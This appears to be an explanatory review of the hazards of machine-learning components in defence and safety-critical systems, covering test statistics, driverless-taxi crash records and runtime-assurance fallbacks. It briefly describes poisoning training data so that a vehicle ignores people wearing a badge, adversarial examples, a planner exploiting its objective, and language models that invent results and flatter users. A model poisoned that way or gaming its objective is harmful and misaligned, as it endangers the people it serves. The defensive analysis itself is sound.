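# Mitigations for the hazards of AI in defence and safety-critical systems, and the evidence on how well they work

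## What the hazards are and which ones researchers found unsolved

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, train brakes and missile guidance. Engineers have become very good at building such systems from conventional hardware and software. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies.

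Many vehicles, aircraft and military decision aids now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned components can do things that nobody knows how to program, such as picking out a pedestrian in a camera image. But they make mistakes far more often than safety engineers normally accept, and their developers often cannot predict which inputs will cause them. Engineers try to contain the danger with tests, limits on what the system may do, monitors, backup models, human supervisors and mathematical proofs. In 2021 a group at the US Naval Postgraduate School reviewed what was known about such measures and concluded that several hazards did not yet have an effective one.

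### Hazard, risk and mitigation

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to injury, death or serious damage. For example, an uncrewed supply vehicle on a military base might use cameras and a neural network to detect people in its path, and a controller that brakes when the network detects someone. One hazard is that the vehicle is moving towards a person the network has not detected. This condition does no harm by itself, since the person may well step aside, but safety engineers want to make it rare.

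Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and engineers commonly multiply the two. If, to use invented numbers, the network misses a person once in 10,000 trips and one miss in twenty causes an injury, the vehicle injures someone about once in 200,000 trips. A mitigation is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or its consequences less severe. A better camera reduces the number of misses. Limiting the vehicle to walking pace gives people more time to move and makes any injury milder.

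No system is free of risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level. The National Academies committee says this level depends on the setting, and the same aircraft may have one tolerable risk in airline service and another in military use. For critical functions, the usual target is about one error in a billion. The best image classifier the committee cites correctly labels 97 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, so its error rate is roughly thirty million times the target. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and one wrong label doesn't necessarily cause a crash. A supply vehicle, for example, takes many pictures of the same person as it approaches. Even so, the committee's conclusion that learning methods cannot close the gap on their own seems hard to dispute.

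### Why a learned component has no specification to check

Conventional software starts from a specification, which states what the program must do for each kind of input. The supply vehicle's brake controller might have the rule "if an obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance, apply full braking". Engineers can verify the program by reading the code against that rule, running it at the boundary values and, if the program is small enough, proving that it always complies. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), the full report of the naval study, distinguishes verification from validation, which means checking whether the specification captures what people actually want.

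Nobody can write the equivalent rule for "person". A camera image is a grid of perhaps several million brightness values, and no known formula separates the grids that show a person from the grids that do not. So developers collect images, have people draw boxes around everyone who appears in them, and let a training algorithm adjust the network's parameters until its answers match the boxes as closely as possible. In symbols, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

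$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ the boxes a person drew on it, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output, $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong output and $n$ the number of images. The data and this training objective are the only specification.

The formula is an average, so rare cases hardly count. If 50 images out of 10,000 show a soldier crouching behind a pallet, a network that fails on all 50 can still be right 99.5 percent of the time. The formula also covers only the $n$ images in the collection, so it doesn't directly constrain the network's answers on any others. Someone has to choose $\ell$, and if the penalty for missing a person equals the penalty for reporting one who isn't there, training will count the two errors equally, although missing a person is much worse.

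The National Academies committee regards a specification by data as permanently incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of sensor readings. To use a model beyond its training images, engineers have to assume smoothness, meaning that an input between known examples gets an answer between theirs. Kroll and Berzins point out that this assumption fails for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Such an image can be very close to one that the network handles correctly.

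Some claims about a learned component can still be checked. Engineers can set bounds and show that any behaviour within them is safe. Kroll and Berzins accept this as a partial solution, but caution that such claims rest on assumptions about the world that are hard to validate and can stop being true.

### The Naval Postgraduate School study

The US Navy's Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity must judge how likely an unwanted event is and make risk decisions about a weapon's use, but the standards available to it assumed explicitly programmed software. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division therefore sponsored a study, which ran through 2021 with money from the Naval Research Program. *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021) summarised the results that December, and the full report followed a year later.

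Three computer scientists and eight students, seven of them serving officers, reviewed the literature on AI hazards and possible mitigations in a research seminar. The students also explored case studies of how well particular mitigations had worked. The team developed one new defence against adversarial examples, but its overall verdict is a judgement of other people's publications. The team did not test a set of mitigations on a vehicle or weapon and count failures.

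Most of the hazards that the team identified stem from the missing specification. The most obvious is poor generalisation, in which a model does well on data that resemble its training set and badly on other data. Kroll and Berzins cite hospital models that predict sepsis in intensive-care patients. Early results drew praise, but later studies found that a model that worked in one hospital worked less well in another, or became less accurate in the same hospital over time. An overall score can hide the same weakness within a single test. For example, a network that identifies aircraft parts could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well if helicopter parts are rare.

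Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee describes several causes. The training data may never have covered part of the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which the system should work. Developers may have trained the model on simulated scenes that differ from real ones. Situations that were rare in training may also become common in use. The supply vehicle, trained on images of adults in uniform, would face this last kind of shift if its base suddenly filled with evacuated families. In war the shift can be abrupt. Kroll and Berzins give the example of an enemy fielding a new type of vehicle, which an image-recognition system will fail to identify or even flag as new.

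Biased data deviate systematically from reality, and analyzing the data may not reveal the deviation. In one medical project that Kroll and Berzins describe, a model for sorting pneumonia patients treated asthma as a sign of low risk, although asthma raises the risk. The hospitals that supplied the data admitted asthmatic patients immediately, some of them straight to critical care. These patients therefore did better than average, but the model's data did not include the extra treatment. Analysis of the data alone would not have revealed the error, but doctors caught it using their medical knowledge.

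Other hazards arise in the people who operate or supervise the machine. Supervisors can become complacent when a system nearly always works. Their attention drifts and their skills fade, so they are poorly prepared to take over when the automation hands back control. Mode confusion means that the operator misunderstands what state the machine is in. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain meant to slow down, did not realise that the throttles for the ship's two propellers were no longer locked together, and turned into the path of a tanker, and ten people died. Alarm fatigue is the habit of ignoring warnings after too many false ones. Before a Washington Metro train hit a stopped train in 2009, killing nine people, dispatchers had received an alarm about the faulty track circuit responsible, but they were getting around 8,000 such alarms a week.

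Kroll and Berzins group these human problems under automation bias, a term that more narrowly means the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The accidents they use are well documented, but neither the ship's controls nor the railway's alarms contained a learned component, so they are evidence about people who supervise automation in general. An AI component is unlikely to make the supervisor's job easier in this respect, but the accidents alone aren't enough to determine how much harder it makes the job.

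An enemy can also create hazards, either by using adversarial examples or by poisoning the training data, which means altering it so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, if an attacker removed the boxes from every training image of a person wearing a particular badge, the supply vehicle's network would learn to ignore people with that badge. Evidence of tampering is hard to find, whereas thefts of secret data often come to light eventually. Kroll and Berzins consider the extent of tampering largely unknown.

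The last hazard is a fault in the training objective. A route planner that is rewarded for punctual deliveries and penalised only slightly for hard braking may learn to brake late. More data will not fix this, because the planner is doing what its objective rewards.

### Which hazards lacked an effective mitigation

The naval team found at least a partial measure against most of these hazards, and a reason why each fell short.

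| Hazard | Known measure | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Separate error rates for each subgroup of inputs; more varied training data; several models combined | Analysts must already know which subgroups matter; nobody could reliably bound the error on new data |
| Distribution shift | Freshly labelled data from the field; further learning during use | Correct labels are rarely available in the field; further learning can erase what the model knew; surprise events remain |
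| Biased data | Error analysis by subgroup, with experts in the subject | Procedures were immature; an unbiased component does not guarantee a safe system |
| Complacency | Better interfaces and a careful division of work | Attention and skill still decline when the machine does the routine work |
| Mode confusion | Training, experience and clearer displays | These lessen the problem without removing it |
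| Alarm fatigue | Adjusted alarm thresholds | Fewer false alarms can mean more missed dangers |
| Poisoned data | Control of the data from collection to use; mathematical limits on an attacker's influence | Tampering leaves little evidence; the limits depend on assumptions |
| Adversarial examples | Many proposed defences | None was a dependable answer |
| Faulty training objective | Checks of the model against the real world | Effective methods for such checks were missing; detection and mitigation stayed an open question |

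Berzins concluded that current knowledge "does not yet provide effective mitigations for several of these hazards", but did not name them there. Adversarial examples are certainly among them, because Berzins rejects every defence in the literature in the same summary. The list of open research questions suggests most of the others. It includes how a system could give early warning of unfamiliar conditions, how anyone could check that training data cover the events that matter, and how to deal with biased data and faulty objectives.

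In the full report, Kroll and Berzins instead conclude that no complete solutions exist for the known hazards. This is broader than the 2021 claim but less informative, because hardly any engineering hazard has a complete solution. The 2021 claim is more useful to compare with later evidence, since a measure can be effective without being complete, as seat belts are. Together with the table, the 2021 claim suggests that training and better displays help somewhat with mode confusion, but that the team found little to rely on against a determined enemy or a truly novel event.

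### When the enemy sets the probability

Berzins also objected to risk analysis itself. Nearly all earlier work defines risk by the probability of an unwanted event and the severity of its consequences. Engineers who follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), rate hazards on the same two scales. According to Berzins, analysts in practice treat the probability as constant over time. For a navy, however, hostile action is far more likely during a conflict than in peacetime, and the team found no form of risk analysis that allowed for this.

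For the supply vehicle, the chance that someone has painted a deceptive pattern on a wall might be close to zero for years and then rise within a week. An assessor who averaged that chance over the vehicle's service life would underestimate the risk when it was highest.

The objection as stated is probably too sweeping, because reliability engineers do model failure rates that change with time, for instance as bearings wear out. But an opponent, unlike a bearing, responds to the measures taken against it. Kroll and Berzins give the example of junk e-mail, where senders respond to a new filter by increasing their volume and changing their methods to get around it. The probability that an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on the mitigation meant to lower it. Berzins recommended research into game-theoretic risk analysis, in which the analyst models both sides' choices, but did not offer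 a finished method.

### Building a system that tolerates a faulty AI part

Since they could not recommend relying on the learned component, Kroll and Berzins advised engineers to make the whole system fault-tolerant, with mechanisms that detect when the AI part has failed and backups that can do its job by other means. Safety assessors should then check whether the detection works and whether the backup is adequate. If the backup is a person, they should also check the person's training, whether the person can understand from the displays what is going wrong, and whether false alarms are rare enough that people will stay attentive.

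Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach much the same position from the general theory of reliable computing. They define a fault as the cause of trouble, an error as the incorrect internal state that results, and a failure as a departure from the behaviour people expect. In the supply vehicle, the fault is the network's missed detection, the error is an internal map that shows a clear road, and the failure is that the vehicle does not brake. Engineers can try to avoid faults altogether, but that requires a thorough understanding of how the component works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for machine learning. Fault tolerance is less demanding because it only has to catch the error before it becomes a failure.

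Detecting errors is the hard part, because a system can do it only if its designers have defined what a safe state is, and for many hazards that definition refers to things that only a learned component can perceive. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard to build guards for a self-driving car that do not depend on AI to perceive the other traffic. The supply vehicle can partly avoid this problem because a laser rangefinder can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it, though it would presumably also stop the vehicle for tall grass. Kroll and Berzins presented the suitability of established system-safety methods for the task as a hypothesis for future work to test.

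The researchers were more confident about where AI could be used safely and effectively. They saw the best opportunities in controlled environments, where engineers can list the situations that will arise. A fenced depot with no pedestrians comes close to this, unlike a base under attack.

### Judging a mitigation against the 2021 verdict

The naval team did its research in 2021, before today's language models and before AI agents that write and run their own plans. Its hazard list has nothing specific on models that state falsehoods fluently. The National Academies committee, whose account runs to the end of 2024, did consider such models and judged that they still fell short of safety standards because they invent results, adjust answers to what the user seems to want, and can be deliberately manipulated. It also found that older kinds of learned component could not guarantee consistent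 performance across all operating conditions, which is close to what the naval team found. This gives the 2021 verdict some support, but it comes from a second expert reading of partly the same literature, which cannot replace measurements.

Measurements of a mitigation are useful only if they test it against the relevant hazard, because a mitigation can work against one hazard and not another. A second camera on the supply vehicle guards against a dirty lens, but it does not help with poisoned training data if both cameras feed networks trained on the same images.

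A single success rate may not be enough to show how often a measure works. A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a component during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a response. Its missed detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Either rate is of little use alone, since a monitor that flagged every output would never miss an error.

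The monitor would also raise false alarms, about 36 an hour if the vehicle's network processes ten images a second and the monitor wrongly flags one correct output in a thousand. A vehicle that stopped for each of them would deliver very little. Sending them to a human supervisor instead would create another hazard, the alarm fatigue that Kroll and Berzins warned about.

Finally, the test has to match real use. If the vehicle braked for every volunteer in a trial, but the volunteers all walked upright across a dry road at noon in reflective vests, the base commander would still know very little about whether it would brake for a soldier in camouflage kneeling in the rain at night to fix a tyre.

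## Testing before use and how much it can show

Even if the supply vehicle meets kneeling soldiers, rain and darkness as often in trials as it would on the base, the testers still have to decide how many trials are enough. A short calculation gives the number for any safety-critical system, with or without a learned component. For the strictest safety targets, it is far too many to carry out.

### Counting trials without a failure

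Let $p$ be the probability that the vehicle fails to brake in one encounter with a person. It then gets through $n$ independent encounters without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that number is small, a clean record would be a surprising result for such a bad vehicle, and testers can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below $p$. Their confidence is

$$C=1-(1-p)^n$$

For 95 percent confidence, $(1-p)^n$ has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

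$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

Testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. At one encounter every two minutes, that takes 1,000 hours, which is tedious but possible. They need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support a claimed rate of one failure per billion hours. Running day and night, a single vehicle would take about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand vehicles would take about 342 years.

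The 95 percent means, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean that the vehicle is 95 percent likely to be good enough. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so ten runs past the same volunteer in the same light count for less than ten independent trials. A single failure raises the number of trials required from about $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$.

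In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They gave the example of a typical aviation requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

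Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how fast a program improves as developers find and fix its faults. One program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each remaining bug is rarer than the one before, so it takes longer to find.

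They did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. But a flight controller or a network that monitors the road handles ten or more inputs a second.

This argument concerns only what tests can show, and a program may well be far more reliable than that. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise held that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, recognises the difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although it highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software. Makers of conventional flight software can partly compensate by checking the code against its specification,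 but developers of a learned component have to rely more on testing, which cannot show that the component meets the reliability target.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing required by using what assessors already know. They give the uncertain failure rate a prior distribution (the assessor's beliefs before the test) and update it with the results. The 2019 road-testing paper warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who fills in its details for convenience risks dangerously unsound reasoning.

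The paper's answer is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs that they can defend, then does the calculation with the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no worse than some goal $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is no worse than a looser bound $p$. The least favourable prior places all of the good probability exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the bound is

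$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For a bound of 1 in 10,000 and a goal ten times stricter, an assessor who starts 90 percent sure that the system meets the goal needs about 8,300 trials without failure to become 95 percent sure that it meets the bound, compared with 30,000 under the earlier rule. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 32,700, and one who starts at 95 percent needs none. A strong prior can therefore replace most of the testing, so the main question becomes whether that prior is justified.

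*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test mileage needed for a self-driving vehicle to a feasible level. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests in which some failures occur, as they will on public roads. But prior confidence reduces the required testing only by a modest factor. To show a rate of one failure per billion hours, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence would still need around 830 million hours of testing. That confidence also needs a basis, such as long experience with similar systems, which a new kind of neural network doesn't have.

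### Averages and held-out data

All these formulas treat $p$ as a single number, but for a learned component it is an average over easy and hard inputs and changes with their proportions. Suppose the supply vehicle's network misses 1 in 10,000 people who are standing and 1 in 20 who are kneeling. If 1 percent of the people in the test are kneeling, the overall miss rate is about 6 in 10,000. If the vehicle then moves to a repair yard where half the people are kneeling, the rate rises to about 250 in 10,000, although the network is the same.

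Kroll and Berzins cite systems for processing images of people that were reported to have high overall accuracy but very low accuracy on dark-skinned women. Overall scores can also reverse a comparison. Detector A may beat detector B both by day and by night, yet score worse overall because the testers ran A mostly at night, when detection is harder. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, which Kroll and Berzins say is quite common in practice.

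The naval team's remedy was to measure each subgroup separately, but the sample-size rule then applies to each one. If kneeling people appear in 1 percent of encounters, testers who want 30,000 kneeling trials must either stage them or run 3 million unstaged trials. Kroll and Berzins also doubt that software can find the important subgroups by itself, because any automatic grouping depends on analysts' choices that the data do not determine.

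The usual source of test data also makes results too optimistic. Developers commonly set aside part of their collected data before training and test the finished model on it. This held-out testing shows whether the model has merely memorised its training images. But the held-out images come from the same cameras, places and weeks as the rest, so if nobody photographed the base in fog, the model is not tested on fog. Kroll and Berzins therefore treat even careful held-out testing as an optimistic estimate of the error in use. They cite a study in which researchers rebuilt standard image benchmarks from new pictures and found that leading models did poorly on them. Kroll and Berzins take this as a sign that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark, though the models could also have done poorly because the new pictures were slightly harder.

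### Why sepsis models did not carry over

The hospital sepsis models from the naval study are a useful case because their problems had several causes. Sepsis is common and treatable, but it is hard to recognise and accounts for a large share of hospital deaths. According to Kroll and Berzins, later investigations found that models relied too much on particular features, that care teams differed in how they made and recorded decisions, and that some staff were better placed than others to work around the tool's weaknesses.

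A model that uses recorded decisions as inputs can do well in testing but poorly elsewhere. Suppose doctors in one hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect sepsis. A model trained there can learn to treat the order as a warning sign, and it will score well on held-out patients from the same hospital. In a hospital that orders the test for everyone, the order gives no information about which patients have sepsis.

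A model's alarms can also be correct less often where a condition is rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling patients apart. In an invented example, a model catches 80 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other patients. Among 1,000 intensive-care patients, 200 of them with sepsis, it raises 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two in three alarms are correct. Among 1,000 patients on a general ward, 20 of them with sepsis, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Only about one in seven alarms is then correct, and nurses will soon learn to ignore them.

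Kroll and Berzins describe the causes of the decline but not its size, so their account is better evidence of why models fail to transfer than of how badly they fail. They also raise a problem that military users of decision aids will recognise. Because a sepsis score only advises a clinician, hospitals could use it without a formal approval process. Yet the score changes the clinician's judgement, so the clinician's earlier record is weak evidence of how well the two will perform together.

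### What simulation adds

Testers can use simulation to produce rare and dangerous events on demand. For example, they can simulate a child entering the road ten thousand times, changing only the angle of the sun, without putting anyone at risk. Waymo, the company that runs the largest US driverless taxi service, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the collision, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

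Such results show how a system performs in the situations that someone thought to model. They do not show how often those situations arise, and Kroll and Berzins say that nobody can ensure that simulated data have the same distribution as the real data of a future conflict. Their example is a system that looks for submarine periscopes. Real sightings are too scarce to train or test on, so developers may simulate them, but the sightings that matter will come from a war that has not happened. A billion simulated hours therefore cannot replace the 3 billion real ones in the calculation above unless the simulator has passed a test of comparable strength.

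The US military's operational test office, DOT&E, takes a similar position in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It accepts simulation because nobody can run live tests of every combat scenario, but calls for continual checks of the simulators, including statistical comparison of their predictions with physical tests. For the supply vehicle, that might mean predicting its stopping distance on wet gravel and then measuring it in a real test.

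### The crash record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide the strongest evidence that a system with learned components can work safely outside the laboratory. Waymo publishes its own figures, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, has made an independent count in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that comparison.

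| Source | Miles without a human driver | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where the taxis drive | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Human drivers in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to police |
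| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Human-driven vehicles generally, and recent models separately | 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general group; 90% fewer than recent models |

It is hard to compare Waymo fairly with human drivers because Waymo must report even tiny bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. For injury crashes, Waymo adjusts the human figures to include the estimated 32 percent that people never report. Teoh and colleagues instead read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have or might have done so in 22 percent of cases, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver.

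The choice of comparison group changes the result a good deal. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its taxis with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the independent study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. The gap is presumably because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to risky districts, while the independent study averages over a wider area. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90 percent below the human rate in its own analysis and about 76 percent below it in the independent study. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, however, the independent study found a reduction of only 35 percent. In Austin the rate was 3 percent higher than for humans, but this figure is based on two crashes.

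The overall result is more believable because the improvement is largest in the types of crash that depend most on the car's own driving. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it would expect from human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often, though that difference could be due to chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports and compares the mix of crash types. Its findings are consistent with this pattern, but it doesn't use mileage, so it cannot show whether crashes are rare.

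These comparisons with human drivers have some serious limits. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a vehicle safe. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, although Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, includes little or no snow and does not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the taxis keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates. One of them, Cruise, shut down its driverless service in 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian.

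Deaths are still too rare to support firm conclusions. The human drivers in the independent study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. By the $3/p$ rule, a fleet must drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven twice that distance, but each fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it, raises the required distance, and two raise it above 280 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

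Waymo's record also falls far short of aviation's standard of once in a billion hours. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, which is one every 4.5 million hours if the taxis average 20 miles an hour. That is more than 200 times the aviation rate. The record is still much better than the naval study's finding of poor generalisation would suggest. However, it covers a complete service, with several kinds of sensor, remote staff who can advise cars in unclear situations and a narrow operational design domain, so it does not measure the error rate of the learned components.

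### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software releases. The company pools the miles because each release has too few for firm conclusions on its own. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but it gives weaker support for claims about the current release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the version of the software the claim is about.

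Learned components make this problem worse. A programmer who corrects one rule in a conventional brake controller can often show which other behaviour depends on it. But retraining the supply vehicle's network on pictures of kneeling soldiers changes parameters that also affect how it handles everyone else. Kroll and Berzins note that nobody can repair such a model one failure at a time, so developers have to measure its overall error rates again.

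On the strictest view, every update resets the count of clean trials to zero. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes less strict methods that carry over some of the old evidence if assessors can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. In the earlier example, if the assessor was 90 percent sure that the old version met its goal and is 90 percent sure that the update did no harm, confidence in the new version starts at 81 percent. Reaching the bound then takes about 16,600 clean trials, twice as many as before. Monitors can check for drift during use, but they do not replace the missing test evidence.

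### Testing AI for the US military

Frequent updates are now US defence policy. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense), told the department to have the latest AI models ready to deploy within 30 days of their public release. Permission to run new software on military networks usually takes three to six months. Completing even the modest target of 30,000 trials in 30 days would mean running about 42 an hour around the clock. A computer can easily put that many questions to a language model, but a test range could hardly stage that many encounters between a vehicle and people.

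According to Courtney, DOT&E's 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems addresses one weakness described above by requiring the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. But the armed services have no common standard for how many samples a test needs or which statistical methods are acceptable, and one service's test authority does not have to accept, or even review, another's results.

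There is even less guidance on what happens after the first release. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traced an imaginary AI programme through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The core guidance offered weak or no direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage a decline in its performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each programme office has to find and interpret them. This was a study of documents, so some offices may manage better in practice than their instructions suggest.

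DOT&E's annual report, published in March 2026, calls for large and sustained investment in test facilities, including ones that can imitate AI-enabled threats, and for testers with deep technical expertise and advanced training. It also says testers should measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and that surveys are often the only way to do so.

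## Limits on the system's actions and backup controllers

Engineers can let an unreliable learned component drive a supply vehicle if its mistakes cannot do much harm. They might fence off the route, limit the speed, or fit a separate device that brakes when something gets too close. Safety then depends mainly on these safeguards, which engineers can specify and check in the usual way.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, says developers have to justify the whole system, because Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can gain enough confidence in an AI component by itself. It allows developers three claims. The first is that the system tolerates the component's failures, because no output could cause harm. The second is that a wrong output could cause harm, but other equipment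 or people will prevent it. The third is that the AI removes bigger risks than it adds.

One system can rely on different claims for different hazards. For the supply vehicle, parking in a poor spot is tolerable, an automatic brake may prevent collisions, and the army may accept the remaining risk because no driver is exposed to ambush.

The advantage of claiming tolerance is that nothing has to detect the error, but the developer has to know every possible output and show that they are safe in every combination. The supply vehicle can safely drive at 15 m/s and can safely turn its wheels fully to enter a loading bay, but doing both at once could roll it over. Adelard expects this kind of proof to work only for simple outputs or physically confined machines. It also notes that a random number generator could pass the same test, so the developer still has to show that the AI is useful.

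Claims about benefits need a comparison with the alternatives, because UK regulators expect risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. A robot that inspects a radioactive room spares a worker the exposure, but if it breaks down and someone has to fetch it, that may be more dangerous than the inspection would have been. The comparison is harder when the risk moves from one group to another. For example, an uncrewed supply vehicle protects army drivers but might hit pedestrians.

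### Design domains, fences and caps

The simplest limit is a declared operational design domain, but it is also the weakest if nobody enforces it. A rule against driving in fog has no effect unless a person or device detects the fog and stops the vehicle. Rules about place are easy to enforce because a geofence only has to compare the vehicle's satellite position with a stored boundary. Rules about lighting are much harder to enforce, and Adelard says that automatically checking whether an image meets a lighting condition may be infeasible with current technology.

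Developers can get around this by choosing a stricter domain that a simple device can check. For example, they could let the vehicle drive only between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., instead of "in good light". They can also put lamps and light meters along the route.

Other limits act on the machine's outputs. Conventional software can cap the speed command at 5 m/s, whatever number the network produces. A physical interlock makes a dangerous action mechanically or electrically impossible, for instance by preventing two cooling valves from closing at the same time. In a war, physical limits such as ditches have the extra advantage that they still work when an enemy jams or fakes the satellite signals that a geofence depends on.

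Every limit makes the system less useful. Adelard distinguishes the safe region, where the system does no unacceptable harm, from the effective region, where testing has shown that it does its job. The system should normally operate where the two overlap. Slowing the supply vehicle from 20 m/s to 5 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 60 m to less than 6 m, but lengthens a 2 km trip from 100 seconds to 400. The longer trip is fine for crates of food, but perhaps not for blood, or for any cargo on a road under fire. A fence that keeps the vehicle away from all pedestrians also prevents it from delivering food to the barracks.

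### How runtime assurance works

A fixed speed cap has to suit the worst case, so the vehicle crawls even when the road is empty. Runtime assurance lets the learned controller drive normally until danger is near. Computer scientists developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. On the supply vehicle it would work as follows:

1. The neural network, which is the untrusted controller, issues steering and speed commands.
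2. A trusted monitor measures the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest solid object, using its own speedometer and laser rangefinder.
3. A switching rule compares that distance with the distance the vehicle needs to stop.
4. If the margin runs out, a switch disconnects the network and hands control to the fallback, which applies full braking. Engineers have verified the fallback in advance.
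5. A separate rule decides when the network may drive again.

The switching distance depends on the speed $v$, the delay $t$ before the brakes act, and the deceleration $a$:

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle travels 10 m before the brakes act and 50 m while braking, so it needs 60 m to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the vehicle moves 2 m between checks, so the monitor needs to switch at 62 m. If it switched at 60 m, a vehicle with 61 m left at one check would have only 59 m at the next.

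The same formula sets a top speed. If the rangefinder reliably detects a person only within 40 m, the vehicle must be able to stop within that distance, which limits it to 16 m/s, or less after allowing for the time between checks. A better rangefinder would justify a higher limit, but a better neural network would not.

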